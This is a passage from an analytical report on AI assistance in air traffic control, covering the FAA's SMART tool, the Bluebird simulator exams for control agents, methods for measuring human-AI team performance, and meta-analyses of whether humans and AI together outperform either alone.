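People can reject SMART's suggestions at several points. FAA specialists in Washington review the data and send recommendations to the command centre, which passes them to the facilities concerned. Pope (2026) reports in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* that local managers then decide whether to act on them. That would put SMART at about Level 1B in EASA's scheme. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart, according to the FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*.

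### Seven weeks of results

The FAA launched SMART on 21 September 2026 for flights at Washington's two main airports and nearby Baltimore. On 10 November it announced that it was expanding the system to all 22 of its en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports. It reported that SMART had by then helped find new routes for 180 flights. These flights saved an average of 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel each.

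That comes to 30 hours of flying and about 14,000 gallons of fuel over 50 days. The reroutes involved fewer than four flights a day, at three airports that together handle well over a thousand. The figures don't show whether traffic managers would have found the same routes without SMART, or whether the changes delayed other flights. The results are encouraging for the individual reroutes but are little evidence of the software's effect on overall delays.

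The FAA expanded the system before answering its critics. In September, Duffy had promised "a slow roll into the airspace" (Ryan, *Duffy*, 2026). On 9 October, more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to suspend the Washington rollout until it answered questions about safety evaluations, training and oversight. They also asked about a planned 90-day evaluation and the standard SMART would have to meet before going nationwide. The FAA announced the expansion 40 days before 20 December, which would have been 90 days after the launch. The announcement did not address the questions about testing and training, according to Ryan's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (2026).

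The questions are reasonable even though SMART doesn't control aircraft. If it underestimated the traffic in a sector, managers might send more aircraft there than the controller could comfortably handle. The local manager is supposed to prevent this, but may find it hard to check a forecast built from 200 data streams.

Three days after the announcement, the FAA stopped departures across the country for more than four hours. It ruled out SMART as the cause and blamed ageing equipment (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*). *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (CBS News, 2026) cites sources who said an update to the air traffic control network had led to a system crash. Keeping aircraft on the ground is also a safe response when planning software fails. It would not be enough if software that separated aircraft failed,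 because someone would still have to keep the aircraft already in the air apart.

### Software that takes the trainee controllers' exam

Project Bluebird is a partnership between the University of Exeter, the Alan Turing Institute (the UK's national institute for data science and AI) and NATS, which runs much of Britain's air traffic control. Its researchers build "agents", programs that give instructions to aircraft in a simulator.

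*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes a detailed simulator of the high-level airspace around London, including all 32 of its sectors. It was built with data on more than 20 million flights since 2016. An agent can control one sector while aircraft elsewhere follow the paths of real flights.

Aircraft in the simulator climb and descend at different rates, as real ones do. In a test on a week of real traffic, Pepper and colleagues' predictions of how fast Boeing 737-800s would descend were wrong by 566 feet per minute on average, compared with 1,009 for a standard model. An error of 566 feet per minute lasting two minutes would put an aircraft more than 1,100 feet from its predicted height. That is more than the minimum vertical separation, so it would be unsafe to rely on a forecast that two aircraft will narrowly miss each other.

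New controllers at NATS learn to allow for this on a five-month basic course, which ends with simulator exams. Carvell and colleagues gave two agents a version of these exams with three 30-minute exercises in a fictional sector. Instructors watched and graded each run, and a qualified assessor made the final judgement. The agents sent instructions directly through the software, so the exams did not test radio skills. The researchers also left out human factors, such as how a trainee recovers from a mistake.

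The agent Hawk follows rules its developers wrote after interviewing experts. Falcon instead searches for efficient flight paths by repeatedly adjusting its plans.

| Assessor's grade | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
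| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

Neither agent passed, because a candidate must be satisfactory in every area. But in the comments on safety, the assessor recorded no case of either agent letting aircraft get closer than the minimum distance. Hawk failed because it gave one unsafe instruction and six times did not ensure that aircraft would stay apart.

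Suppose one aircraft needs to climb through another's altitude. An agent might allow the climb because it predicts that the two will pass safely. A good trainee would stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft until the two had passed, so that they would stay apart even if the radio failed. If the researchers had counted only losses of separation, both approaches would have looked perfect.

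Hawk improved impressively in seven months, but its final grades are based on only 90 minutes of traffic per test. If the August test used the same exercises as the first, Hawk's developers had also already received detailed feedback on them. The grading seems fair to machines. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 runs, and they agreed moderately well (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement). They were as consistent about agents as about human trainees.

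These results are weak evidence of what machine learning can do in this job. Hawk is conventional automation, since people wrote its rules. Bluebird has developed five agents, some of which learn by trial and error, but the published grades cover only Hawk and Falcon. AI has also improved considerably since August 2025, and newer agents might do better.

Pepper and colleagues think agents are already close to human performance in routine situations. That seems optimistic, because the exam comes near the start of a controller's training and uses simpler traffic than real control. They still regard approval for live use as a significant long-term challenge, because regulators would rightly demand evidence of safety. Meanwhile, agents could help test new airspace designs before human controllers try them.

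### Making the airspace simpler

It may be easier to simplify the airspace than to build an agent that can handle all its complexity. If a controller can send an aircraft in any of 72 directions, five degrees apart, and to any of 20 heights, there are 1,440 combinations for one aircraft and more than two million for two.

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, Mallard, that keeps aircraft on fixed satellite-guided routes, so it only has to choose lanes, heights and speeds. Each route has a parallel lane 3.5 nautical miles to either side, which puts aircraft in the two outer lanes 7 nautical miles apart, comfortably more than the minimum separation. Mallard simulates each plan up to an hour ahead, with different winds and slow responses from pilots, and checks that aircraft would stay apart if they lost radio contact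 for 15 minutes. If it predicts a problem, it tries another plan.

So far, Mallard has resolved conflicts only in simplified scenarios, and controllers have reviewed its reasoning. Keeping aircraft in lanes is like giving a driverless metro its own track, which makes the metro easier to automate. But thunderstorms can force aircraft out of their lanes when controllers are already busiest.

In continental Europe, the air traffic organisation Eurocontrol is developing a prototype called ARGOS. Carvell and colleagues consider it the closest any system has come to automating controllers' decisions. As of January 2026, it was not yet in operation and used rules of thumb instead of the latest AI techniques.

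Automating simple traffic, the obvious first step, may save little labour. The London centre combines its 32 sectors into 5 to 15 groups, depending on demand. One controller is normally in charge of each group, often with a second who plans ahead. A system that could handle only quiet periods would take over when the centre needed the fewest controllers.

### The promise not to replace controllers

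In April 2026 Duffy answered "hell no" when CBS News raised the idea of AI replacing controllers and managing the airspace. The controllers' union takes the same position. Its president, Nick Daniels, said that month that "humans will separate airplanes," according to AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September*. He also welcomed the idea of software that helps manage the airspace "before the day even begins". Air Space Intelligence's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, likewise described the contract as an opportunity to support controllers.

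The promise is credible for SMART, because SMART doesn't do the part of the job that Daniels wants to protect, but it is less informative about later software. A technical finding that AI can't replace controllers would need evidence from tests like Bluebird's, and Duffy didn't cite any. Those tests suggest that the agents of 2025 weren't ready, but they can't support a promise that AI will never replace controllers.

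It is better understood as a policy, which a later secretary could change well before the 12-year contract ends. It is also partly reassurance. Duffy was asking Congress for another $6 billion to $10 billion to bring AI into air traffic control, and *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (Rose, 2026) reports that the overhaul comes amid rising public anxiety about AI.

Britain has the same technical evidence but is more open to automation. At Heathrow, NATS is testing Aimee, an AI system that watches aircraft through cameras and alerts controllers to possible problems. According to Scientific American, Aimee might someday make some decisions itself, and the regulator could give it more functions once it has proved safe.

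### Too few controllers

AI could reduce the number of controller positions without anyone losing a job, because many positions are vacant. The FAA employs about 11,000 controllers and wants 12,563, according to TechSpot's *Air traffic control assisted by AI could arrive*. Its earlier target was 14,633, so lowering the target eliminated 2,070 vacancies. There is no evidence that the FAA lowered it because of AI.

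The current 11,000 controllers would each have to handle about 14% more traffic to do the work of 12,563, and 33% more to make up for the shortage against the old target. Software that helped them do this safely would relieve overworked controllers. It would also weaken the case for hiring the rest, so the vacant positions might be eliminated.

SMART could have a similar effect without making any controller faster. It takes staffing into account, so managers could use it to steer traffic away from understaffed centres. That would reduce delays but also make the shortage easier to tolerate. Growth in traffic would have the opposite effect, as it did for airline pilots.

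### Towers without windows

Airport controllers have traditionally worked in towers because they need to see the runway. In a digital tower, they watch camera footage on screens instead. Aimee adds software that can check, for example, whether an aircraft's tail has cleared the runway. Heathrow and Singapore's Changi Airport have both tested it.

Controllers who watch an airport through cameras can work somewhere else. Controllers in Sundsvall, Sweden, have handled flights at Örnsköldsvik, another Swedish town, since 2015, and London City Airport's controllers have worked in Hampshire since 2021. Moving controllers this way doesn't eliminate any positions if each airport keeps its own controller.

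Fewer controllers are needed when one person can cover several airports. Suppose three small airports are each open 16 hours a day and need one controller on duty. Staffing them separately takes 8.4 full-time controllers working 40-hour weeks, before breaks and leave. If one person can watch all three from a remote centre, the number falls to 2.8. Cameras and data links could make this cut possible without any AI.

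When one controller covers three airports, the main difficulty is that two may need attention at once. If each airport needs the controller's full attention 10% of the time, at random, the needs of two or more will overlap for about 27 minutes of a 16-hour day. Timetables could keep scheduled flights apart, but not emergencies. If software such as Aimee halved the attention each airport needed, the overlap would fall to about seven minutes. Sharing a controller would then be much easier to justify, and two-thirds of the positions could be cut even though a person still made every decision.

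## How is the performance of a human-machine team measured?

Before one controller takes over three airports, someone has to measure whether the arrangement is safe. Accident counts measure safety most directly, but they come too late to guide a design and are usually too small to show whether it is safe.

Suppose airlines fit a new cockpit assistant to aircraft that make 500,000 flights a year. At the 2025 accident rate, those aircraft would have about seven accidents in ten years. If the assistant doubled the rate, they would have about 13, but for the first few years nobody could tell the increase from bad luck. Something similar happened when computer screens replaced dials in airliners. The change initially led to a spate of "automation-assisted accidents", according to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*. Principles for designing automation around the pilot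 followed in the 1990s.

### Why separate tests aren't enough

Testing the machine and the operator separately does not show how well they will perform together. Suppose that software misses 5% of conflicts between aircraft, that a controller working alone misses 10%, and that the controller acts on every warning. If the two sets of misses were unrelated, the team would miss only 0.5% of conflicts. But some conflicts may be hard for both to detect, and a controller who expects a warning may look less carefully. If the controller caught only half of the conflicts that the software missed, the team would miss 2.5%, five times as many.

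Conventional reliability analysis estimates how likely a person is to make an error in a predefined task. *TEAM-SimHRA* (2026) instead looks for failures that arise from interaction between people, such as a team suppressing a member's safety concern. It uses language models to simulate control-room staff, so researchers can easily repeat a scenario, but the results are reliable only to the extent that the models behave like real crews.

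Standalone tests are still necessary. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) argues only that they measure something different from team tests. It recommends cheaper substitutes for team tests while a design is still changing, and tests with real participants when a system is close to deployment.

Team tests can measure outcomes, such as how often aircraft came too close and how long they were delayed, but a good outcome can be due to luck. The Bluebird agents failed their air traffic control exam on safety even though the assessor recorded no loss of separation. Overall accuracy can also mislead when the important events are rare. If one pair of aircraft in a hundred is heading for a conflict, software that always reports "no conflict" is right 99% of the time, so testers should count missed conflicts and false alarms separately.

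Measures of progress partway through a task can be misleading. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, give the example of a robot that is approaching its target quickly but is about to enter a dead end. They also point out that designers can't tell from outcomes how to improve the system, which is why researchers also measure what happens to the operator.

### Workload

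A team can get a good result while its operator is close to overload. The best-known measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart developed at NASA in the 1980s. *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006), a survey of 550 studies that used or reviewed the index, reports that it originally focused on how many crew members an aircraft needs.

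The operator first rates six sources of workload from 0 to 100. The operator then compares them in pairs, 15 pairs in all, and each time picks the one that contributed more to the workload. As *An examination of the interrelationships among NASA-TLX dimensions utilizing the DEMATEL method* explains, the weight of each source is the number of times the operator picked it, divided by 15. Here is an invented result for a controller after a busy half-hour:

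| Source of workload | Rating | Times picked | Rating × times picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Time pressure | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Performance (high means poor) | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Frustration | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 15 | 940 |

The overall score is 940 divided by 15, or about 63. Researchers can instead skip the comparisons and take the plain average of the six ratings, a version that *Validation of the Raw National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index* examines. For this controller the plain average is 45, so a weighted score from one study is not comparable with an unweighted score from another.

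NASA calls its questionnaire the gold standard for subjective workload, but it has limits. Operators usually fill it in after the task, so one score may cover 28 quiet minutes and two frantic ones. People also use rating scales differently, which may be why the A350 pilots flying alone rated the same failures anywhere from 0 to 10. According to an expert checklist in the HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), the original publication reported no measure of the scale's reliability. Hart found, however, that over 20 years the scores had responded reliably to changes that mattered in experiments. The questionnaire is therefore more useful for comparing two designs with the same operators than for setting a maximum safe score.

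Testers can also give the operator a second task to see how much attention is left for it. Olsen and Goodrich describe an experiment in which people did mental arithmetic while driving a robot. With a more autonomous robot, they solved many more problems and drove slightly better. Testers can use this method in a simulator, but not with an air traffic controller who is handling real aircraft.

### Situation awareness

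Low workload can be a bad sign, because a controller may feel relaxed after overlooking a conflict. Researchers often test situation awareness with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). They stop a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask questions whose answers the simulator has recorded. They might ask a controller where each aircraft was, whether any two were on course to come too close, and how soon that would happen. The score is the proportion of correct answers.

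SAGAT partly tests memory, and a controller who can look up an altitude in a second may have no reason to memorise it. The questions can also change what the controller pays attention to, since someone who has just answered a question about two aircraft will probably check them when the simulation resumes. SAGAT also can't be used with real traffic, because it requires freezing the task. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested two types of brain sensor, one on 24 people and the other on 29, as an alternative that doesn't interrupt the work.

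Other researchers ask questions while the task continues and the screens remain visible. The best-known version is the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which measures how quickly and how accurately people answer. A quick answer suggests that the controller already knew it or knew where to look. But the questions add work, and a slow answer may only mean that the controller was busy.

Mica Endsley, who developed SAGAT and so isn't a neutral judge, compared the two methods in a 2021 meta-analysis. UC San Diego's *Situational Awareness* summarises it as favouring SAGAT for teams. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a broader review that drew on 14 earlier ones, reached a similar conclusion. It identified 38 tools and found limited evidence for most of them. SAGAT had the most extensive evidence of validity, though users found it awkward.

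*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) combined 87 studies and found only a moderate association between situation awareness and task performance. Even a perfect measure of awareness wouldn't fully predict outcomes, because an operator may understand a danger but have no time to act, or software may resolve a conflict that the operator never noticed.

### Time to take over

When a machine hands control back, testers time how long the operator takes to respond. The result depends heavily on what they count as a response. A pilot might touch the controls within two seconds but need another 20 seconds to work out what to do. In the A320 experiment, one newly woken pilot judged himself unfit to act, but the timings didn't show this.

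Average response times can also hide dangerously slow responses. Suppose ten pilots each have 15 seconds to take over. If nine respond in 8 seconds and one takes 48, the average is 12 seconds, but one pilot was far too late. Testers should report the slowest times as well as the average. They should also start the clock when the problem begins, because the time the machine takes to detect it leaves the pilot less time to respond.

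### Does the team beat its members?

In a hypothetical test, a controller and an AI system each judge whether two aircraft will come too close in the same 100 traffic situations. The controller alone gets 80 right (H = 80) and the AI alone gets 90 right (A = 90). When the controller sees the AI's advice before making the final decision, the team gets 86 right (HA = 86).

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguish two ways to judge such a result:

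- Augmentation is HA − H, the improvement over the person alone. Here it is 86 − 80 = 6.
- Synergy is HA − max(H, A), the improvement over whichever of the two does better alone. Here it is 86 − 90 = −4.

The manufacturer could truthfully say that the AI improves controllers' decisions, and so could somebody who wanted to remove the controllers because they make the AI's decisions worse. If the law requires a controller, the AI can't work alone, so augmentation is the more useful figure. If the question is whether to keep the controller, synergy matters more, though a score of −4 wouldn't settle it, because the 100 situations leave out the rest of the controller's job and the AI might do much worse on situations unlike those in the test.

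Many experiments can't measure synergy because they never test the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, compiled 1,955 comparisons between people working with AI and people working alone, but only 171 also included a score for the AI working alone. In those 171, the human-AI teams did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone.

A team's score also depends on how it divides the work. The same controller and AI might not score 86 if the AI made each decision and the controller could only veto it. Hughes and Habli offer researchers a checklist for describing the team they tested, which would make it easier to see whether a result applies elsewhere.

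### Trust and reliance

Asking the controller how much they trust the AI may not explain why the team did worse than the AI alone. Trust is a feeling, and it can differ from reliance, which is what the controller does with the AI's advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people may trust a system highly because it agrees with them, or distrust it but have to rely on it anyway.

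The simplest measures of reliance record how often people follow advice or change their minds. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two. The "switch fraction" is how often people abandon their first answer for the AI's. "Weight of advice" is how far they move towards the AI's answer. If a controller expects two aircraft to pass 4 miles apart, the AI predicts 8, and the controller settles on 7, the weight is three-quarters. Neither measure depends on whether the advice was good.

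A better test records whether each piece of advice was correct and whether the operator accepted it. Suppose two teams use the same AI on the 100 traffic situations, and each gets 86 right:

| Number of situations | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 84 | 78 |
| Correct advice rejected (under-reliance) | 6 | 12 |
| Incorrect advice accepted (over-reliance) | 8 | 2 |
| Incorrect advice rejected | 2 | 8 |
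| Right final decisions | 86 | 86 |

Team A accepts eight of the AI's ten mistakes, and Team B accepts two. This difference would become important if the AI got worse, for example in unusual weather. If the AI were right in only 70 situations and each team still accepted the same proportions of good and bad advice, Team A would get about 71 right and Team B about 85.

However, Team B isn't necessarily safer on an ordinary day. It rejects twice as much correct advice as Team A, and if that advice included warnings of real conflicts, rejecting it could be deadly.

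Researchers can learn more by asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice and then letting them revise their answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes two ratios based on this procedure. "Relative AI reliance" is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. "Relative self-reliance" is the share in which the person kept their answer, out of those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

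Suppose that in both teams the AI is right on 18 of the controller's 20 initial mistakes, the controller is right on 8 of the AI's 10 mistakes, and the controller never changes an answer that matches the AI's. Team A could reach its score by switching to the AI's answer in 12 of the 18 cases (67%) and keeping the controller's in 2 of the 8 (25%). Team B could do so by switching in 6 of the 18 (33%) and keeping the controller's answer in all 8 (100%). In both of Team B's "over-reliance" cases, the controller and the AI independently made the same mistake, so the controller had no correct answer to keep. A team that always knew which of the two to believe would get 98 right, for a synergy of 8.

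Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked people to decide before seeing the AI's advice. This procedure doesn't match work in a control room, where a controller with 40 seconds to prevent a collision has no time to record a preliminary answer. Committing to an answer may also make people think harder about the advice than they would at work.

### How many machines can one person supervise?

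Olsen and Goodrich estimate fan-out, the number of machines one person can look after, from two times. Neglect time is how long a machine keeps working acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator spends on it when it needs help:

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a drone can fly for nine minutes unattended and then needs one minute of help, the fan-out is 9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10. While the operator helps one drone, the other nine keep flying. By the same formula, if each Waymo remote worker were always busy and every request took a minute, a ratio of 43 cars per worker would mean each car needed help once every 43 minutes. The workers presumably have some idle time, so the cars must need help less often.

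The formula assumes that the machines need help one after another. *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) criticises it for assuming ideal conditions and ignoring false alarms. If each of the ten drones needed help 10% of the time, at random, two or more would need help at once about 26% of the time, and at least one would have to wait. With five drones, this would happen about 8% of the time.

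A storm could cause longer delays than random overlaps, because all ten drones might need help at once and the last would wait nine minutes. A drone with a nearly flat battery can't wait in the air the way a taxi can often wait at the side of the road. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) also had to assume some independence between the robots to predict a team's performance.

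Neglect time also depends on the operator's confidence. If the operator checks each drone after four minutes although it could safely fly unattended for nine, the fan-out drops from 10 to 5. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) distinguished how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator thinks it can. They found that the two most common fan-out models, which don't make this distinction, overestimate how many robots people can handle.

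Instead of using the formula, testers can add machines until the team's performance stops improving. This takes many trials, and the resulting number may still be too high for safety-critical work, because another drone could increase deliveries while also making a crash more likely. A safer method would be to work out how long a machine can wait for help, then limit the fleet so that the operator can reach every machine in time, even when several need help at once.

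### A checklist for designers

These measures can show that a team has a problem without showing what to change. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, by Barry Kirwan of Eurocontrol, gives designers 165 requirements, written as questions, to use while they can still change the system. Kirwan reviewed about 70 years of research on people and machines, from Fitts's list onwards, and looked for gaps that AI would create. His requirements also draw on European AI law and EASA's guidance, and 51 of them also appear in EASA's guidance.

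The questions cover eight areas, from early design to the organisation's readiness to use the system. The largest area, with 44 questions, is about whether operators can make sense of the situation and the AI's advice. For example, designers have to say whether operators can reject a task, and whether they have enough information to take over safely if the AI unexpectedly returns control. Designers also have to say whether operators can check the true state of the system on displays that don't depend on the AI, and whether operators have seen the AI give wrong advice during training.

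Between December 2023 and January 2025, the questions were tested on three prototypes, usually in a day-long session with the designers. One prototype helps a single pilot recover from a shock, such as a lightning strike, by highlighting the instrument that needs attention. The review of this prototype raised 27 issues for the designers to consider. Another prototype suggests up to three diversion airports in less than a minute, a search that can take a crew 12 to 15 minutes.

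The remaining prototype recommends a new order for aircraft using a runway and soon puts it into effect if the tower controller does nothing. Anyone measuring reliance on this system would have to distinguish controllers who agreed with the advice from those who hadn't noticed it, because both would appear to have accepted it.

The design teams found the reviews useful, which is good evidence that the questions reveal problems but weaker evidence that they make the finished system safer, since nobody compared the results with those of unreviewed designs. Some of the answers were also more favourable than they should have been. One question was whether users trust the AI without over-trusting it and have learned to recognise its mistakes. The recorded answer was yes, because the pilots and controllers knew these were prototypes, but nobody had taught them to recognise the mistakes. A better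 test would have been to give them some deliberately wrong advice and count how often they accepted it.

### The limits of simulators

Simulator tests with professionals are usually small. The prototype for startled pilots was tested in two rounds, with five pilots and then 12, and the diversion prototype was tested with 12. If all 12 pilots in a test handle a failure correctly, the true error rate could still be as high as 22% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 pilots with no errors. Studies of reliance are often that large. Those in Raees and Papangelis's review had an average of 309 participants, but 20 of the 22 studies used novices.

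Participants also expect something to go wrong, because they know researchers rarely recruit crews for uneventful flights. A sudden emergency can disrupt a pilot's thinking for about 20 seconds, half the time available in the earlier example of two airliners on a collision course. Pilots who are waiting for an alarm may avoid most of that delay, which would make their takeover times misleadingly short. Researchers could hide one emergency among many ordinary sessions, but they would have to pay for every session and would collect very little data.

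Short tests also miss changes that take months. Existing measures mostly cover immediate results or user satisfaction, and rarely whether people keep their own abilities, according to *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026). A decline in those abilities can therefore look like progress. Suppose that after a year with the AI, the controller's unaided score falls from 80 to 70 while the team's score stays at 86. Augmentation rises from 6 to 16, although the team is no better than before and the controller would do worse if the AI failed. Testers therefore need to repeat the unaided test and report its score separately.

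Kirwan suggests running simulations for months to see how people's habits change as they work with an AI system. Few professional operators could spend that long away from their jobs, so much of the evidence would have to come from real operations. Kirwan considers monitoring especially important in the first six to twelve months after a system enters service.

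## Do people and AI do better together than either does alone?

In experiments so far, people and AI working together have usually done worse than the better of the two alone, though they tend to do better than people alone. Some arrangements in medicine have done better than either alone, largely because the person and the AI made different mistakes.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that had each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, which gave 370 comparisons. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.23 on the Hedges' g scale) but better than people alone (+0.64).

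Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores (their standard deviation), with a correction for small samples. Researchers use it to pool experiments that measured different things. On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, −0.23 would be a loss of 2.3 points and +0.64 a gain of 6.4. So the AI helped people considerably, but the stronger of the two, person or AI, would usually have scored higher working alone.

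The average hides large differences between experiments:

| Type of experiment | Average synergy (g) |
|---|---|
| People alone did better than AI alone | +0.46 |
| AI alone did better than people alone | −0.54 |
| Decision tasks, with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks, such as writing or making images | +0.19 |

The figure for creation tasks comes from only 34 comparisons and could be zero, though it is significantly higher than the figure for decision tasks. Judging whether two aircraft will come too close is a decision task. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

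In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. EASA would call most of these systems Level 1B, so the disappointing results apply to one of the most cautious ways of introducing AI.

### When does overruling the AI help?

In one of the experiments, people did several tasks with the same screen layout and an equally accurate AI. One task was to spot fake hotel reviews, and another was to classify pictures of birds.

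| Correct answers | Fake hotel reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| People alone | 55% | 81% |
| People with AI | 69% | 90% |

A review is either fake or genuine, so anyone who overrules the AI either corrects a mistake or creates one. Per 100 reviews, the AI alone would have made 27 mistakes, and people using it made 31. People therefore created four more mistakes than they corrected. For example, they could have overruled the AI 20 times, correcting 8 mistakes and creating 12.

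If people and the AI made mistakes independently, only the person would be right on about 15 reviews in 100 (0.55 × 0.27), and only the AI on about 33 (0.45 × 0.73). The AI would be right in more than two-thirds of the disagreements. With the birds, the person would be right in 22 disagreements and the AI in 14, so siding with the person would more often be correct.

But people who always trusted themselves would have got only 81% of the birds right, and the teams got 90%, so people must also have been good at recognising when the AI was right and they were wrong. If the errors were independent, the person or the AI, or both, would have been right on 95% of the birds, so the teams came close to the best possible result. They fell far short of the equivalent ceiling for hotel reviews, which was 88%. Thomas Malone, one of the researchers, suggests in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best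 together* that people who are better at a task are probably also better at judging when to trust the AI.

This weakens the case for having a person approve every decision. If software becomes better than controllers at spotting conflicts between aircraft, giving controllers the final say could make flying less safe. As AI improves, more tasks will move into the group that AI does better than people, where synergy averaged −0.54.

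The controller could still do other parts of the job without reviewing every decision. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. Their average synergy was +0.22, but three experiments are far too few to rely on.

### Do newer AI systems change the result?

Most of these experiments predate today's AI, and the losses showed some sign of shrinking. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the meta-analysis found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022 and 2023.

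The trend hasn't continued. *AutoAnalysis*, the October 2026 follow-up by Vaccaro and colleagues, covers only generative AI and draws on an almost entirely different set of experiments. It found an average gain over people alone of +0.53 and an average synergy of −0.35. When eight unusual experiments were left out, the average synergy was still −0.20.

AI agents did nearly all the work of finding these studies and extracting their results, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The synergy figure comes from just 54 experiments. Still, two largely separate sets of evidence now support the same conclusion. Teams that divided the labour did better in the new analysis, but the researchers tested many such factors and regard this finding as a lead for further research.

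*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, doctors without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Doctors with access to GPT-4 did only slightly better than those without it, and much worse than GPT-4 alone.

The most encouraging recent result is from *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026), which analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with an AI. People alone got 55.5% right and GPT-4o alone got 71%, but people working with GPT-4o did better than either. A weaker model, which got 39% right alone, still raised people's scores by about 16 percentage points. People also improved on questions that the AI couldn't answer alone, so they weren't just copying its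 answers.

Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to an older experiment, in which 1,621 people received an answer and an explanation from an AI but couldn't reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. A conversation seems to give people a chance to find the flaw in a bad answer. Talking it through could help an airline dispatcher planning tomorrow's routes, but a pilot 40 seconds from a collision doesn't have time to do that.

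People's ability when working alone was also only moderately correlated with their ability when working with AI (0.64 at most). An airline that wanted pilots who work well with AI would therefore have to test for that separately.

### Are trained operators different?

Some participants in these experiments were doctors, but many were students or people recruited online. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study was one session of about 30 decisions, with no practice. Researchers told at least some participants whether their answers had been right in only 10 of the 74 papers, so most people had little chance to learn when they could trust the AI.

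Synergy averaged +0.12 in studies that gave this feedback and −0.17 in those that didn't. The gap was wider among studies that also explained the AI's answers, which averaged +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. This evidence is tentative because none of the studies tested the effect of feedback directly, and those that gave it may have differed in other ways.

Pilots and controllers have years of practice, but they don't always get useful feedback. A controller who responds to a warning about two aircraft by turning one of them will never find out whether they would have passed safely. Simulators can show what would have happened without the turn.

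Most of the experiments also treated each decision as a separate problem. In air traffic control, turning one aircraft changes what the controller has to do about the next. An operator who has supervised a reliable machine for hours may respond differently from a volunteer who has just started a half-hour test.

The biggest gap in the evidence concerns rare emergencies. Suppose software makes ten mistakes in 100,000 decisions, and one of them causes a collision. With a controller checking its work, the total rises to 15, but all 15 cause only short delays. The controller has lowered accuracy but prevented a collision, which matters more than the extra delays. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same argument for keeping people in high-stakes work, if those people prevent the most serious errors. We can't tell from their data whether operators would do so, and a controller might just as easily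 cause a collision by wrongly overruling the software.

Given the meta-analyses, an airline or regulator that relies on a person to catch the machine's mistakes should have evidence that the person catches more mistakes than they add. The meta-analyses don't, however, prove that operators make automated systems less safe.

### Why independent errors help

Two imperfect judges can do much better than one if they fail on different cases. Suppose a radiologist and an AI each find 800 of 1,000 cancers on breast scans, and the hospital follows up every scan that either of them flags. The table uses invented figures to compare two ways of working.

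| Of 1,000 cancers | Radiologist reads without seeing the AI's answer | Radiologist sees the AI's answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Both find | 640 | 760 |
| Only the AI finds | 160 | 40 |
| Only the radiologist finds | 160 | 80 |
| Neither finds | 40 | 120 |

In the middle column the errors are independent, so the pair misses only 4% of the cancers (0.2 × 0.2).

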